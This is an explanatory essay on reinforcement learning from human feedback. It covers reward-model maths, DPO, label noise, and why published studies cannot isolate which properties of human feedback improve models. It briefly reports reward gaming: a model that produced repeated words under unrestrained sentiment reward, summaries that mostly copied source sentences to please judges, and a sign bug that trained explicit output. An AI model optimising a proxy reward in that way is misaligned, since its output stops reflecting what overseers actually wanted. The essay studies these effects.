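# Which kinds of human feedback are good? Why RLHF studies do not say, and what a systematic comparison would need

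## How does a human judgement change a model, and what about it can vary?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for tuning a language model to give answers that people judge better. The model first learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. This makes it fluent, but it also reproduces whatever that writing contains, including false and abusive passages. Nobody knows how to write a formula that scores how helpful or well explained an answer is, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. RLHF turns many thousands of these preferences into a training signal.

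The modern version began with simulated robots and Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) paid contractors to compare pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and trained the controlling software on a score fitted to those comparisons. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. The usual example is InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes. About 40 screened contractors first wrote sample answers for the model to imitate, then ranked the model's answers to some 33,000 prompts.

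### One verdict, step by step

Suppose a user asks why bread goes stale faster in the fridge. The starting policy (the language model before any tuning on feedback) produces two answers. Answer A is that starch recrystallises faster in the cold, and answer B is that the air is dry. A human judge reads both and picks A. The developers save the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected one as a preference pair. The judge's reasons are not recorded unless the form had a place for them. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, points out that "chosen" means only better than the other answer shown, so both may be wrong.

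The developers then train a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a single number. They usually start it from a copy of the language model with a new final layer, and they fit it under the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption dating from 1952 that the chance of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between two scores:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

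Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts who wins. Likewise, an answer's score has meaning only relative to other scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change the predictions.

Suppose the reward model scores A at 2.4 and B at 1.4. The gap is 1, so the formula predicts that a judge picks A 73% of the time. The training loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the judge's actual choice. If the judge picks A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the judge picks B, it is −ln 0.27, or 1.31.

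Training adjusts the scores to bring the loss down, and the strength of the pull on the gap equals the probability that the reward model had given to the *other* verdict. A verdict for A widens the gap with a pull of 0.27; a verdict for B narrows it with a pull of 0.73. So changing this one verdict reverses the direction of the adjustment and makes it almost three times as strong. At a gap of 3 the imbalance is about twenty to one, and it takes some twenty verdicts for A to offset a single verdict for B. (Christiano and colleagues softened this by assuming that judges answer at random 10% of the time. No prediction can then exceed 95%, and no single contrary verdict can cost more than about 3.)

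With many verdicts on similar pairs, the gap between the two answers' scores settles where the predicted share matches the actual share. Random labelling errors can therefore shrink the gap without changing which answer scores higher. If 73% of judges prefer A and 30% of the labels are reversed at random, the share for A falls to 59% and the best-fitting gap shrinks from 1 to 0.37, but A still scores higher. A test that only counts how often the reward model puts the better answer first would barely detect the damage.

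Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found this pattern in practice. Wu trained two reward models, one of 86 million parameters and one of 2 billion, on a public set of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic, swapping between 0% and 50% of the labels. The smaller model's average score gap halved when 16% of the labels were swapped, and the larger model's when 33% were. (By the arithmetic above, a gap of 1 halves when a little under a quarter of the labels are swapped, though a network in which all pairs share parameters need not follow it.) Yet swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Accuracy also declined slowly in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), falling from 0.84 to 0.76 on a standard reward-model test when half the training labels were replaced by arbitrary ones. With two options, an arbitrary label is right half the time, so this is equivalent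 to reversing roughly a quarter of the labels.

The shrunken gaps matter when a reward model is used to choose between answers. Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and selected the answer that each reward model scored highest. With 50% of labels swapped, the selected answers were no better than random ones, even though the corrupted reward model's own scores for them kept rising as the number of answers to choose from grew. Wu judged quality with the reward model trained on unswapped labels, so the experiment measures loss of agreement with the original data, whether or not that data was good.

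Researchers can also estimate the effect of a single label. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, calculated how a reward model's loss on a small trusted set of comparisons would change if a given training label counted slightly more. They flagged 100 suspicious labels in the Anthropic data, and human reviewers judged 47 of them to be mistakes. Because these labels were selected as suspicious, the result gives little information about the error rate of the whole dataset. A label's estimated effect also depends on the trusted set. A label favouring a long answer looks harmful if the good answers in that set are concise, but may look harmless with a different set.

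### From scores to a tuned model

The policy now generates answers to new prompts, and the reward model, instead of a human judge, scores them. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), then raises the probability of answers that score well. Ziegler and colleagues used at most 60,000 human labels for a task and two million answers generated in training, more than thirty per label. The judgement about stale bread therefore also changes the scores of answers about cakes and fridges that nobody has compared.

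Unchecked, the policy drifts towards text that scores well and reads badly. Ziegler and colleagues show what happened when they rewarded a model for positive sentiment with no restraint: it produced strings of repeated words. The usual restraint is a penalty on KL distance, a measure of how far tuning has moved the policy from its starting point. For each answer the policy receives

$$r - \beta \log\frac{\pi(\text{answer})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{answer})}$$

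where $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi$ is the probability under the current policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the starting policy, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If tuning has made an answer 20 times as probable as it was, the logarithm is about 3. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the value Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries, the answer loses 0.3 from its score. With 0.03, their value for summaries of Reddit posts, it loses 0.09. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model learned its scores, and it preserves some variety. A fixed $\beta$ does not fix the distance, however. Ziegler and colleagues found that repeated runs with the same $\beta$ sometimes ended at quite different KL distances, which made the models hard to compare, so in some experiments they adjusted $\beta$ during training to hit a target distance.

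Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a shortcut through all this. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the penalised objective ties each reward function to a single best policy, so that one can read the reward off the policy. An answer's implicit score is $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more probable the policy makes it than the starting policy did. (A further term depends only on the prompt and cancels when one answer's score is compared with another's.) Putting these implicit scores into the Bradley–Terry loss gives

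$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(\text{chosen})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{chosen})} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(\text{rejected})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{rejected})}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped curve that turned a gap of 1 into 73%. There is no separate reward model and no reinforcement-learning loop, and the starting policy inside the formula keeps the KL restraint in place implicitly, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains.

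Before training, every implicit gap is 0 and the loss on every pair is 0.69. With $\beta$ at 0.1, reaching a gap of 1 means shifting the relative odds of the two answers by a factor of about 22,000, or about 5% per word-piece over an answer of 200 word-pieces. The judge's verdict acts on the policy directly. It makes the starch answer more probable and the dry-air answer less so, and the opposite verdict would do the reverse. As with a reward model, pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly have a larger effect on the update. In basic DPO the policy writes no new answers during training, so it learns only from the stored pairs.

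### What can vary

Every stage above took the verdict as given. In practice a developer has made a string of choices before any verdict arrives. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, observes that technical reports often justify these choices only partly, or not at all. The feedback properties that matter most for language models are these:

| Feedback property | What a developer can change | Where it enters the loss |
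|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Expertise, background, screening | Which answer carries the "chosen" label, and how reliably |
| Instructions and time | Criteria, wording, minutes per item, access to references | The same |
| Form of the answer | Choice, ranking, rating, ties, strength of preference | Whether the label is all-or-nothing or graded |
| Prompts and answers shown | Topic, difficulty, which model wrote the answers | Which scores the loss compares |
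| Merging | Majority vote, averaging, removal of some judges | Whether a split among judges survives |
| Number | Pairs, and verdicts per pair | How many terms the loss adds up |

A food chemist and a hurried passer-by may disagree about the bread answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes a common way to represent this: multiply the gap between the answers' scores by a reliability factor for each judge. If A scores 1 point higher, a judge with a factor of 2 picks A 88% of the time, and a judge with a factor of 0.5 picks it only 62% of the time. This method treats judges as better or worse reporters of one shared ranking, so it cannot represent someone who reliably prefers the shorter answer.

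Instructions to judges can change a model in ways nobody intended. Ziegler and colleagues told their judges to penalise inaccurate summaries but said nothing about copying. The resulting model's summaries consisted mostly of sentences copied whole from the source (71% of sentences for Reddit posts, 98% for news articles), and judges preferred them to human-written summaries on 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. The researchers suspected that some judges checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. In another run, the instructions told judges to rate sexually explicit text very low, but a bug reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent.

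Wording can also change what the judge is asked. Coyne contrasts "Which best fits company policy?" with questions about what most people would find offensive, or about whether the system should be able to produce an output at all. One judge could answer each question differently without being inconsistent. The time available also limits what a judge can check. The contractors in the robot experiments took three to five seconds per comparison, which is long enough to see whether a simulated robot is walking but too short to look up how bread goes stale. Kaufmann and colleagues cite evidence that judges of language models favour assertive answers over factual ones, because facts are hard to check without outside help.

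Judgements can vary in form, and the form a judge gives can differ from the form used in training. The judge of the bread answers could have given each a mark out of ten, declared a tie, or said that A was much better. Ziegler and colleagues tried ratings from 1 to 10 but gave them up, partly because two good judges would use the scale differently and partly because scores drifted as the model changed. Christiano and colleagues let judges declare a tie and counted it as half a verdict for each side, which pulls the gap towards 0. Lambert notes that some early language-model work collected preferences on an eight-point scale, then reduced them to a two-way label for training.

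Merging verdicts has a similar effect. If seven of ten judges prefer A and all ten verdicts go into training, the best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores is ln(7/3), or 0.85. If the developers take a majority vote first, the data record only that A won. The loss then keeps falling as the gap grows, and only the limits of the network and the length of training restrict the gap. Removing judges before merging can also change the winner. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that leaving out highly inconsistent judges reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

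Even counting the judgements is complicated. The InstructGPT judges ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Pairs from the same ranking are highly correlated, and when the developers shuffled them into the data as though they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Developers also have to decide how to divide a budget between more pairs and more verdicts on each pair. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats the choice of comparisons and the choice of judges as a single design problem.

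### The judgement and the thing judged

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of these choices. It surveys 141 papers and sorts feedback along nine dimensions, such as its intent (to evaluate, instruct or describe), whether it concerns one item or compares several, and how many options the judge can choose from. Preference pairs cover only a small part of this range, because the judge evaluates by comparing two items and choosing one.

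The framework also includes seven criteria of quality, among them ease for the judge, precision (the same judge would say the same thing again), freedom from bias, and informativeness. These criteria can conflict. Giving the judge fewer options probably makes verdicts more consistent, but it also leaves the judge less able to say what was wrong. Most such claims in the framework are reasoned expectations, and it does not rank kinds of feedback by the models they produce.

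Imprecision and bias affect the loss differently. Imprecise verdicts shrink the gaps between scores, as in Wu's swapped labels, while biased verdicts can produce large gaps in favour of the worse answer. A panel that always picks the longer answer would agree perfectly, so high agreement among judges is evidence only of precision. Modest agreement, in turn, can hide a fairly clear preference. The InstructGPT judges agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If all pairs were equally hard, each judge sided with the more popular answer about 84% of the time.

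Metz and colleagues define a piece of feedback as a value attached to a target, which suggests a way to divide the table above. The prompts and answers are the target, while the judge, the instructions, the form of the answer and the merging rule all shape the value. The number of judgements belongs to the dataset as a whole. If a second panel judges the same pairs under new instructions, only the value changes. Collecting new answers from a stronger model changes the target, even if the same people judge them by the same rules.

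The two sides still interact. Experts and amateurs will mostly return the same verdict on an easy pair, so an expert's advantage can only show on hard ones. Wu's results suggest that hard pairs also affect the model more. Swapping 30% of the labels did far more damage when the swaps fell on the pairs with the smallest score gaps. The smaller reward model then reversed 40% of its preferences, compared with 23% when the swaps fell on the clearest pairs. Close pairs had the larger effect even though a single wrong label, taken alone, shifts the model most when the pair is clear. Wu's explanation is that close pairs supply a disproportionate share of what the reward model learns. If so, two panels with the same error rate could produce quite different models, depending on which pairs they got wrong.

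## What did the main RLHF studies compare?

The studies that established RLHF mostly compared a model tuned on one body of feedback with models that had no such tuning. Those comparisons were enough to make the method standard, but they give little information about which properties of the feedback caused the improvement. The direct way to learn whether two panels of judges produce different models is to train the same starting policy twice, once on each panel's verdicts, and compare the results.

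### Robots, games and summaries

Christiano and colleagues tested whether human comparisons could replace a programmed reward. They trained software in three ways: on human comparisons, on comparisons from a synthetic judge that always picked the clip with the higher programmed reward, and on the programmed reward itself. Most of the human judges were contractors, who were given a sentence or two about each task and, for the Atari games, told to play for five minutes first. On all eight robot tasks, software trained on 700 comparisons did nearly as well as software trained on the programmed reward.

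Comparing human with synthetic judges came closest to comparing kinds of feedback. On the robot tasks, human verdicts typically ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient. On most of the games, people did about as well as the synthetic judge or slightly worse, and often matched a synthetic judge that gave 40% fewer verdicts. The researchers suspected that mistakes, inconsistency between contractors and the uneven pace of their work explained the shortfall, but the design could not separate these causes. Each human condition also had only one training run, against three to five for the others. People did clearly better than the synthetic judge in one case, training a simulated ant, apparently because their instructions told them to favour a robot that stood upright.

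Christiano and colleagues also tried scores in place of comparisons, single frames in place of clips, and feedback gathered only at the start of training. Comparisons worked much better than scores on the robot tasks, but neither was consistently better on the games. All these trials used the synthetic judge, which never errs, so they could not test the researchers' main reason for choosing comparisons, which was that people give them more consistently than scores.

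Ziegler and colleagues hired freelance judges through the labelling company Scale AI, and gave Scale written instructions and 50 to 100 worked examples. Scale collected questions on which a few trusted workers agreed, then mixed these with the real ones to find and remove weak judges. Each judge chose the best of four texts. For two style tasks (cheerful continuations of a story and vividly descriptive ones), 5,000 choices were enough for judges to prefer the tuned model to the untuned one in 88% and 86% of cases respectively. For summaries, the tuned model learned to copy but still lost to a simple program that copied the first three sentences of every text, by 45% to 55% on Reddit posts and 40% to 60% on news.

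This study varied two properties of the feedback and had people judge the results. One property was the number of labels. For style, 20,000 labels gave almost the same result as 5,000. For Reddit summaries, the model trained on 60,000 labels beat the one trained on 15,000 on 79% of posts, but lost to the one trained on 30,000 on 60% of posts. It would be odd for extra labels to make the model worse, and the researchers suspected noise, since training runs varied considerably and were expensive to repeat with human judges.

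The other property was the source of the answers. For Reddit summaries, a model whose judges saw fresh answers from the policy as it trained beat one whose judges saw only the starting policy's answers. It won on 64% of posts according to the results table, or 71% according to the paper's introduction. The source made no difference for the style tasks.

### What changed between 2019 and 2020

Ziegler and colleagues concluded that data quality was probably their limiting factor. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tried to improve it in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They hired judges through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling services, Scale and Lionbridge, and paid them by the hour. New judges practised on a shared set of summaries, and sometimes learned immediately which one the researchers had picked and why. The researchers kept only those who met a threshold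 for speed and agreement. They also answered questions in a chat room and during office hours, and dismissed the weakest performers. Before comparing two summaries, judges wrote down what each seemed to mean without having seen the post.

Judges preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model tuned on this feedback to those of the original Reddit posters 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human-written summaries.

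It is tempting to read this as a lesson about labelling. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, warns that noisy feedback can badly damage the final model, and cites Stiennon and colleagues for tracing an earlier result to low-quality feedback. The labels did come closer to the researchers' own judgement. The raw agreement rates are not comparable, because judges chose among four summaries in 2019 and between two in 2020, but one can rescale them so that 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect agreement:

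$$\frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{agreement by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement by chance}}$$

In 2019, researchers and judges picked the same Reddit summary 38% of the time. Guessing would give 25%, so their agreement corrected for chance was 0.17, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect agreement. (The paper's main text reports 46%, which would give 0.28.) In 2020, they agreed 77% of the time on summaries from one model, against 50% for guessing, which gives 0.54. Across the whole training set, they agreed 73% of the time, or 0.46. Agreement among the researchers barely changed, from 0.48 to 0.46, which suggests that the task had not simply become easier.

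Whether better labels caused the better summaries is harder to establish, because a good deal else changed with them:

| | Ziegler and colleagues | Stiennon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 774 million | 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion |
| Starting policy | Pretrained model (in the main version) | Pretrained model, then tuned on human-written summaries |
| Supervision of judges | Through Scale, under time pressure | Direct, between large batches |
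| Form of the verdict | Best of four | Better of two, on a nine-point scale |
| Answers shown | Mostly from the policy in training | From many models, plus human-written summaries |
| Longest summary | 75 word-pieces | 48 word-pieces |
| Training algorithm | PPO | PPO with changes, such as a separate network to forecast the reward |

The starting policy alone may account for much of the visible improvement. In a side experiment, Ziegler and colleagues began from a model already tuned on human-written summaries, as Stiennon and colleagues did a year later. The share of sentences copied whole fell from 71% to 6% on Reddit posts and from 98% to 30% on news, without any change in how the researchers supervised their judges. But the starting policy does not explain all of the improvement, because the researchers found only 11 of 30 of these Reddit summaries accurate, compared with 26 of 30 from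 the copying model, and judges preferred the copying model on 80% of posts.

The models tuned on feedback in 2020 also wrote longer summaries, which explained about a third of their lead over imitation-trained models at 6.7 billion parameters.

Stiennon and colleagues did test label quality within their own data. Leaving out low-confidence labels made the reward model less accurate, and leaving out judges with poorer agreement did not help. Taking the most common verdict of three judges raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the researchers usually collected one verdict per pair so that they could cover more pairs. These results do not show that quality is unimportant, because every judge had already come through the training and removing labels also makes the dataset smaller. The filtering tests also measured only the accuracy of a reward model and did not compare tuned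 policies. At least one later project did filter its labels. For Llama 3, a family of models from Meta, judges recorded four strengths of preference, and the developers trained only on the two strongest, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

### Longer answers and general assistants

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to answer questions using a web browser and to cite what they found. The researchers hired 10 contractors through Upwork and 46 through the labelling company Surge AI, most of them with a degree. Each completed a paid trial of a few hours, which the researchers checked by hand. A comparison took about ten minutes, at least 120 times as long as in the robot experiments. In the interface, judges had to rate the trustworthiness of sources and mark how well the evidence supported each claim before giving an overall verdict.

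The researchers trained the reward model only on the overall verdict, and counted "much better" the same as "better". When they tried also training it to predict some of the extra annotations, its accuracy did not improve significantly. Collecting the annotations might still help even if training on them does not, since a judge who has checked every claim may give a better overall verdict. For most of the project, the interface required every step in 10% of comparisons and made all but the final verdict optional in the rest. Comparing the verdicts from these two groups would have tested this fairly directly.

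Judges preferred the best model's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the most popular Reddit answers 69% of the time. For the Reddit comparison, the judges were new contractors who had much shorter instructions and saw the model's answers without citations. Since the judges, instructions and competing answers all differed, the 13-point difference cannot be attributed to any one of them.

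Nakano and colleagues also compared the system with the same model trained only to imitate the demonstrators, and judges preferred the full system 68% of the time. But the full system wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one that the reward model scored highest, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation. When reinforcement learning replaced this selection, judges preferred the resulting model to the imitation model 58% of the time. The gap between these two models was originally larger, but much of it closed once the researchers tuned the imitation model more carefully.

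*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* extended the method to whatever customers typed into OpenAI's interface, producing InstructGPT. Its main finding is that judges preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. The largest InstructGPT won 85% of comparisons with GPT-3, but 71% when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt. In a preliminary experiment, judges who had given none of the training feedback preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training judges. This makes it less likely that the model had merely learned the quirks of 40 people, but the experiment did not test how the model would have differed if 40 other people had trained it.

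For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic recruited judges on Upwork and on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They assessed workers mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were, rather than on agreement, as Stiennon and colleagues had. They conjectured that people who write well also judge well. Judges chose the more helpful and honest answer or, when they were trying to provoke the model into bad behaviour, the more harmful one. The instructions added that lying isn't helpful, and the researchers presume that this explains why their models became somewhat more honest. It may well, but testing this would require a second group of judges who never saw that sentence.

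Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes feedback on a much larger scale, with more than a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. Over those weeks Meta added judges, the judges gained experience, the conversations grew longer, and better versions of the model supplied the answers. The share of pairs that judges called nearly equal rose sharply. Meta attributes this to the difficulty of telling two good answers apart, which is plausible, but the judges and the conversations were changing too. Lambert reads the reports on Llama 2 and early versions of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, as showing that repeated rounds of RLHF improved the final model. Each round also brought new data, so we can't tell from this what made a round useful.

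The main ways in which feedback varied inside these studies are as follows:

| Study | Feedback property that varied | Difficulty in reading the result |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Human or synthetic judge; scores or comparisons; clips or frames; timing | One run per task with human judges; all but the first used synthetic judges |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Number of labels; source of the answers | Large variation between runs |
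| Stiennon and colleagues | Number of labels; removal of doubtful labels or weaker judges | Measured on reward models |
| Nakano and colleagues | Number of comparisons; use of extra annotations | Measured on reward models |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Training judges or held-out judges | Varied at evaluation only |
| Bai and colleagues | Helpfulness or harmfulness as the criterion; hiring platform | Criterion changed with the kind of conversation |
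| *Llama 2* | Number; judges' experience; length of conversation; source of the answers | All changed together |

### One contrast, many ingredients

Judges preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, a figure that reflects the combined effect of every difference between the two models. OpenAI had added example answers by hired writers, prompts from its customers, rankings by screened contractors and a further round of optimisation, which included some ordinary text to preserve older skills.

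InstructGPT won about 73% of the time against a baseline that had learned from the written examples but not from the rankings. This comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of the feedback, but it doesn't show which properties of the feedback mattered. A developer can set at least six of them, from who judges to how many judgments they give. Two options for each of six properties would give 64 ways to collect the data, and the experiment tested only one of them.

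The two methods being compared can also differ in how much human work went into them. Stiennon and colleagues used thousands of hours of judges' time to collect comparisons, while their imitation-trained model learned from summaries that Reddit users had already written. They acknowledge that a fair test would have put similar effort into high-quality demonstrations, which they thought too expensive. Some of the gap between 61% and 43% may therefore come from the additional careful human work, whatever form it took.

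The researchers could reply that they meant to test a method, so they were right to measure the whole bundle. Someone deciding whether to adopt RLHF needs to know whether that bundle beats the alternative. It also makes sense to settle on one reasonable way of collecting feedback while the algorithm is still changing. The researchers did not promise to rank feedback types, and they were open about improvising their data collection. Stiennon and colleagues had no systematic plan for which models' answers to show, and Nakano and colleagues describe their own sampling as ad hoc, because they reused comparisons collected for other purposes.

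This reply seems right to me as a defence of the studies, but it doesn't justify how people often use them. A developer choosing between paying for better-trained judges and paying for twice as many comparisons learns almost nothing from a win rate of 85%. The partial tests help a little more. Doubling the number of comparisons raised reward-model accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points for Stiennon and colleagues and 1.8 for Nakano and colleagues, but neither study reports the gain from an extra day of training for judges.

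### How much is public about the judges?

RLHF papers vary in how much they disclose about their judges. Critics have complained that the papers almost never say plainly who the judges were, while people who had worked on these systems pointed to the appendices. Christiano and colleagues reproduce their instructions in full but do not explain how they recruited anyone. Stiennon and colleagues publish a voluntary survey of 21 judges, of whom 45% were American and 30% Filipino, and about 85% had at least an undergraduate degree. Nakano and colleagues report that five of their 56 contractors supplied about half of all the data, so even a панel of that size can depend heavily on the tastes of a few people.

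Descriptions across the field are usually less detailed. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, reviewed 50 papers that used human feedback to steer large language models. Almost all relied on crowdworkers for training or evaluation, and at least 13 had their own authors do some of the work, such as writing prompts or evaluating the models. Many of the papers aimed for "high-quality" output without much discussion of whether people agree on what that is.

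Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. He says that, as of 2026, no open model had been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent public sets accompanying models are NVIDIA's HelpSteer releases. One reason for the secrecy is that developers usually buy the data from specialist companies, whose default contracts often forbid its release. Lambert says a small contract costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks, with the early weeks spent on calibration and much of their data likely to be thrown away. A published dataset may therefore leave out the batches that would show how the instructions and the judges improved. Because of the expense, many new teams use AI feedback or an existing reward model instead of human data.

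Full disclosure would still not replace a comparison. With an exact description of Nakano's contractors, a reader would know whose preferences the model learned, but not how the model would have turned out with other people, or with the same people given half the time.

Several of the researchers name such gaps themselves. The InstructGPT team called for more work on broader groups of users and on prompts where people disagree about the right behaviour. Kirk and colleagues concluded that it was unclear how to collect and use feedback efficiently, effectively and without bias. Lambert adds that researchers have hardly studied how small interface changes affect judges, and have not settled whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers, since that person may reward flattery.

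## Why does comparing existing datasets not settle the matter?

Many preference datasets are public, so a researcher can try to compare kinds of feedback without collecting any. The researcher tunes a copy of the same model on each dataset and sees which copy does best on the same tests. This avoids some of the problems of comparing results across papers, because the starting policy, training method and tests stay the same. But the datasets still differ in almost everything that a developer can vary.

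### What the comparisons found

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared 14 datasets in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They used DPO to tune Tülu 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on each dataset, and averaged the results of 11 benchmarks covering skills from coding to safety. The starting model averaged 56.8 and the tuned models between 51.5 and 61.0, so tuning could lower the score. The highest average came from UltraFeedback, about 61,000 pairs in which GPT-4 had rated answers from a pool of 17 language models. The lowest came from a 2024 release from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt and vote between the answers of two anonymous models.

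Size does not explain the differences. Models tuned on UltraFeedback scored more than three points higher than models tuned on either of two datasets of 500,000 pairs. When Ivison and colleagues cut three larger datasets down to UltraFeedback's size, models tuned on them averaged 56.7, 57.8 and 58.4, against 61.0 for UltraFeedback.

Switching from DPO to PPO on the same data raised the average by only 0.7 points. Better reward models and different training prompts made even less difference overall. Ivison and colleagues therefore ranked the quality of the preference data first, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts. The ranking depends somewhat on how many options they compared, since 14 datasets will usually give a wider spread than two algorithms. Still, there is good evidence that the data matter a lot, because the four datasets of equal size differed by up to 4.3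 points, while switching algorithms never changed any average by more than 1.2.

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, used fewer datasets but more models. They tuned eight models on five datasets with identical settings and tested them on 14 benchmarks. TuluDPO, the largest dataset, gave the best average for all eight models. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 50.1 before tuning and between 50.2 and 54.0 after it, depending on the dataset.

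They then used a language model to label every prompt by task, difficulty and clarity, and a separate reward model to score both answers. In four of the five datasets, the reward model agreed with the recorded verdict on only 70–80% of pairs. The disagreements could come from mistakes in the labels or in the reward model's scores. The reward model was also not a fully independent check, because its developers had trained it partly on UltraFeedback, one of the five datasets.

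The task labels suggest another explanation for the differences between datasets. Multiplying each dataset's size by its share of maths prompts gives a rough count of maths pairs, which can be set beside the Llama model's score on MATH, a benchmark of difficult problems:

| Dataset | Pairs | Share on maths | Maths pairs, roughly | MATH score (12.1 before tuning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 272,898 | 16.7% | 45,600 | 22.7 |
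| ORPO | 44,218 | 28.9% | 12,800 | 20.4 |
| UltraFeedback | about 60,000 | 3.6% | 2,200 | 18.8 |
| HelpSteer2 | 10,681 | 3.3% | 350 | 14.9 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | about 55,000 | 0% | 0 | 15.1 |

Apart from the bottom two rows, more maths pairs go with a higher maths score. But the judges also differ from row to row. GPT-4 rated the UltraFeedback answers, people rated those in HelpSteer2, and TuluDPO and ORPO are mixtures from several sources. TuluDPO also contains a good part of UltraFeedback. And the code dataset raised the maths score by three points, although it has no maths pairs.

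Djuhera and colleagues used their labels to build a new mixture, UltraMix, with 190,000 pairs, 81% of them from TuluDPO. It beat TuluDPO by 2.1 points on the Llama model and 2.5 on a Qwen model, despite being 30% smaller. They selected pairs for clear prompts, difficulty, high reward-model scores and a balance of tasks, and they report that no one kind of filter was enough. Another test used HelpSteer3, a newer dataset with human verdicts. Keeping only the pairs on which the reward model agreed with the human verdict raised the average by 0.7 points for Llama and 0.4 for Qwen. This comes closer to testing one property, though discarding pairs also changes which prompts remain.

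In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) tried to measure properties common to all preference datasets, including scale, tolerance of label noise and the information in the pairs. They trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four datasets. Adding data often did not improve results on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. They report that 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, outperformed 140,000 from HH-RLHF, which Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic. The best dataset also varied by task, with UltraFeedback leading on chat, HH-RLHF on reasoning and SafeRLHF on safety.

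Shen and colleagues reversed 30% of the labels to measure how well reward models tolerate noise. The models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, which the researchers call robust. But guessing is right half the time, so the low end of that range can be close to chance. A model whose best accuracy was 70% would be right only 55% of the time if it kept 79% of that accuracy.

For information content, they measured how similar the two answers in each pair were, and compared training on the less similar pairs with training on a random sample of the same size. Choosing the less similar pairs often helped the smallest model but made little difference to models with a billion parameters or more.

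The noise and similarity tests were controlled, since each changed one thing within a dataset, but they do not explain why one dataset works better than another. As Shen and colleagues added noise, reward models trained on HH-RLHF lost confidence faster than those trained on UltraFeedback. Shen and colleagues suggest that the HH-RLHF labels may have been noisier from the start. But they also found that HH-RLHF has many more pairs of similar answers, and a reward model should be less confident about two similar answers even if every label is right. They say that little is known about when and why one preference dataset is better than another.

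### One difference, several explanations

An invented example shows the difficulty. Suppose that a model tuned on dataset A scores 6 points higher than the same model tuned on dataset B. Dataset A has expert judges, prompts from real users and answers from a strong model. Dataset B has crowdworkers, invented prompts and answers from a weak model. If the three effects simply add up, all that the comparison establishes is

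$$\text{judges} + \text{prompts} + \text{answers} = 6$$

The effects could be (6, 0, 0), with the judges responsible for the whole difference, or (0, 3, 3), with the judges having no effect. They could also be (−2, 5, 3), which would mean that A's judges made the model worse but its better prompts and answers more than made up for it. All three explanations fit the result equally well, as do infinitely many others. A developer who has prompts and answers like B's and pays for judges like A's would gain 6 points, gain nothing or lose 2, depending on which explanation is right. Repeating the training runs would measure the 6-point difference more precisely but would not show which explanation is right.

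A third dataset with A's judges but B's prompts and answers would show which explanation is right. The model tuned on it would score 6 points above B under the first explanation, the same as B under the second and 2 points below B under the third. Public datasets rarely overlap in this way because each team tends to use its own judges, prompts and answers, so a new dataset adds only one score but up to three unknowns.

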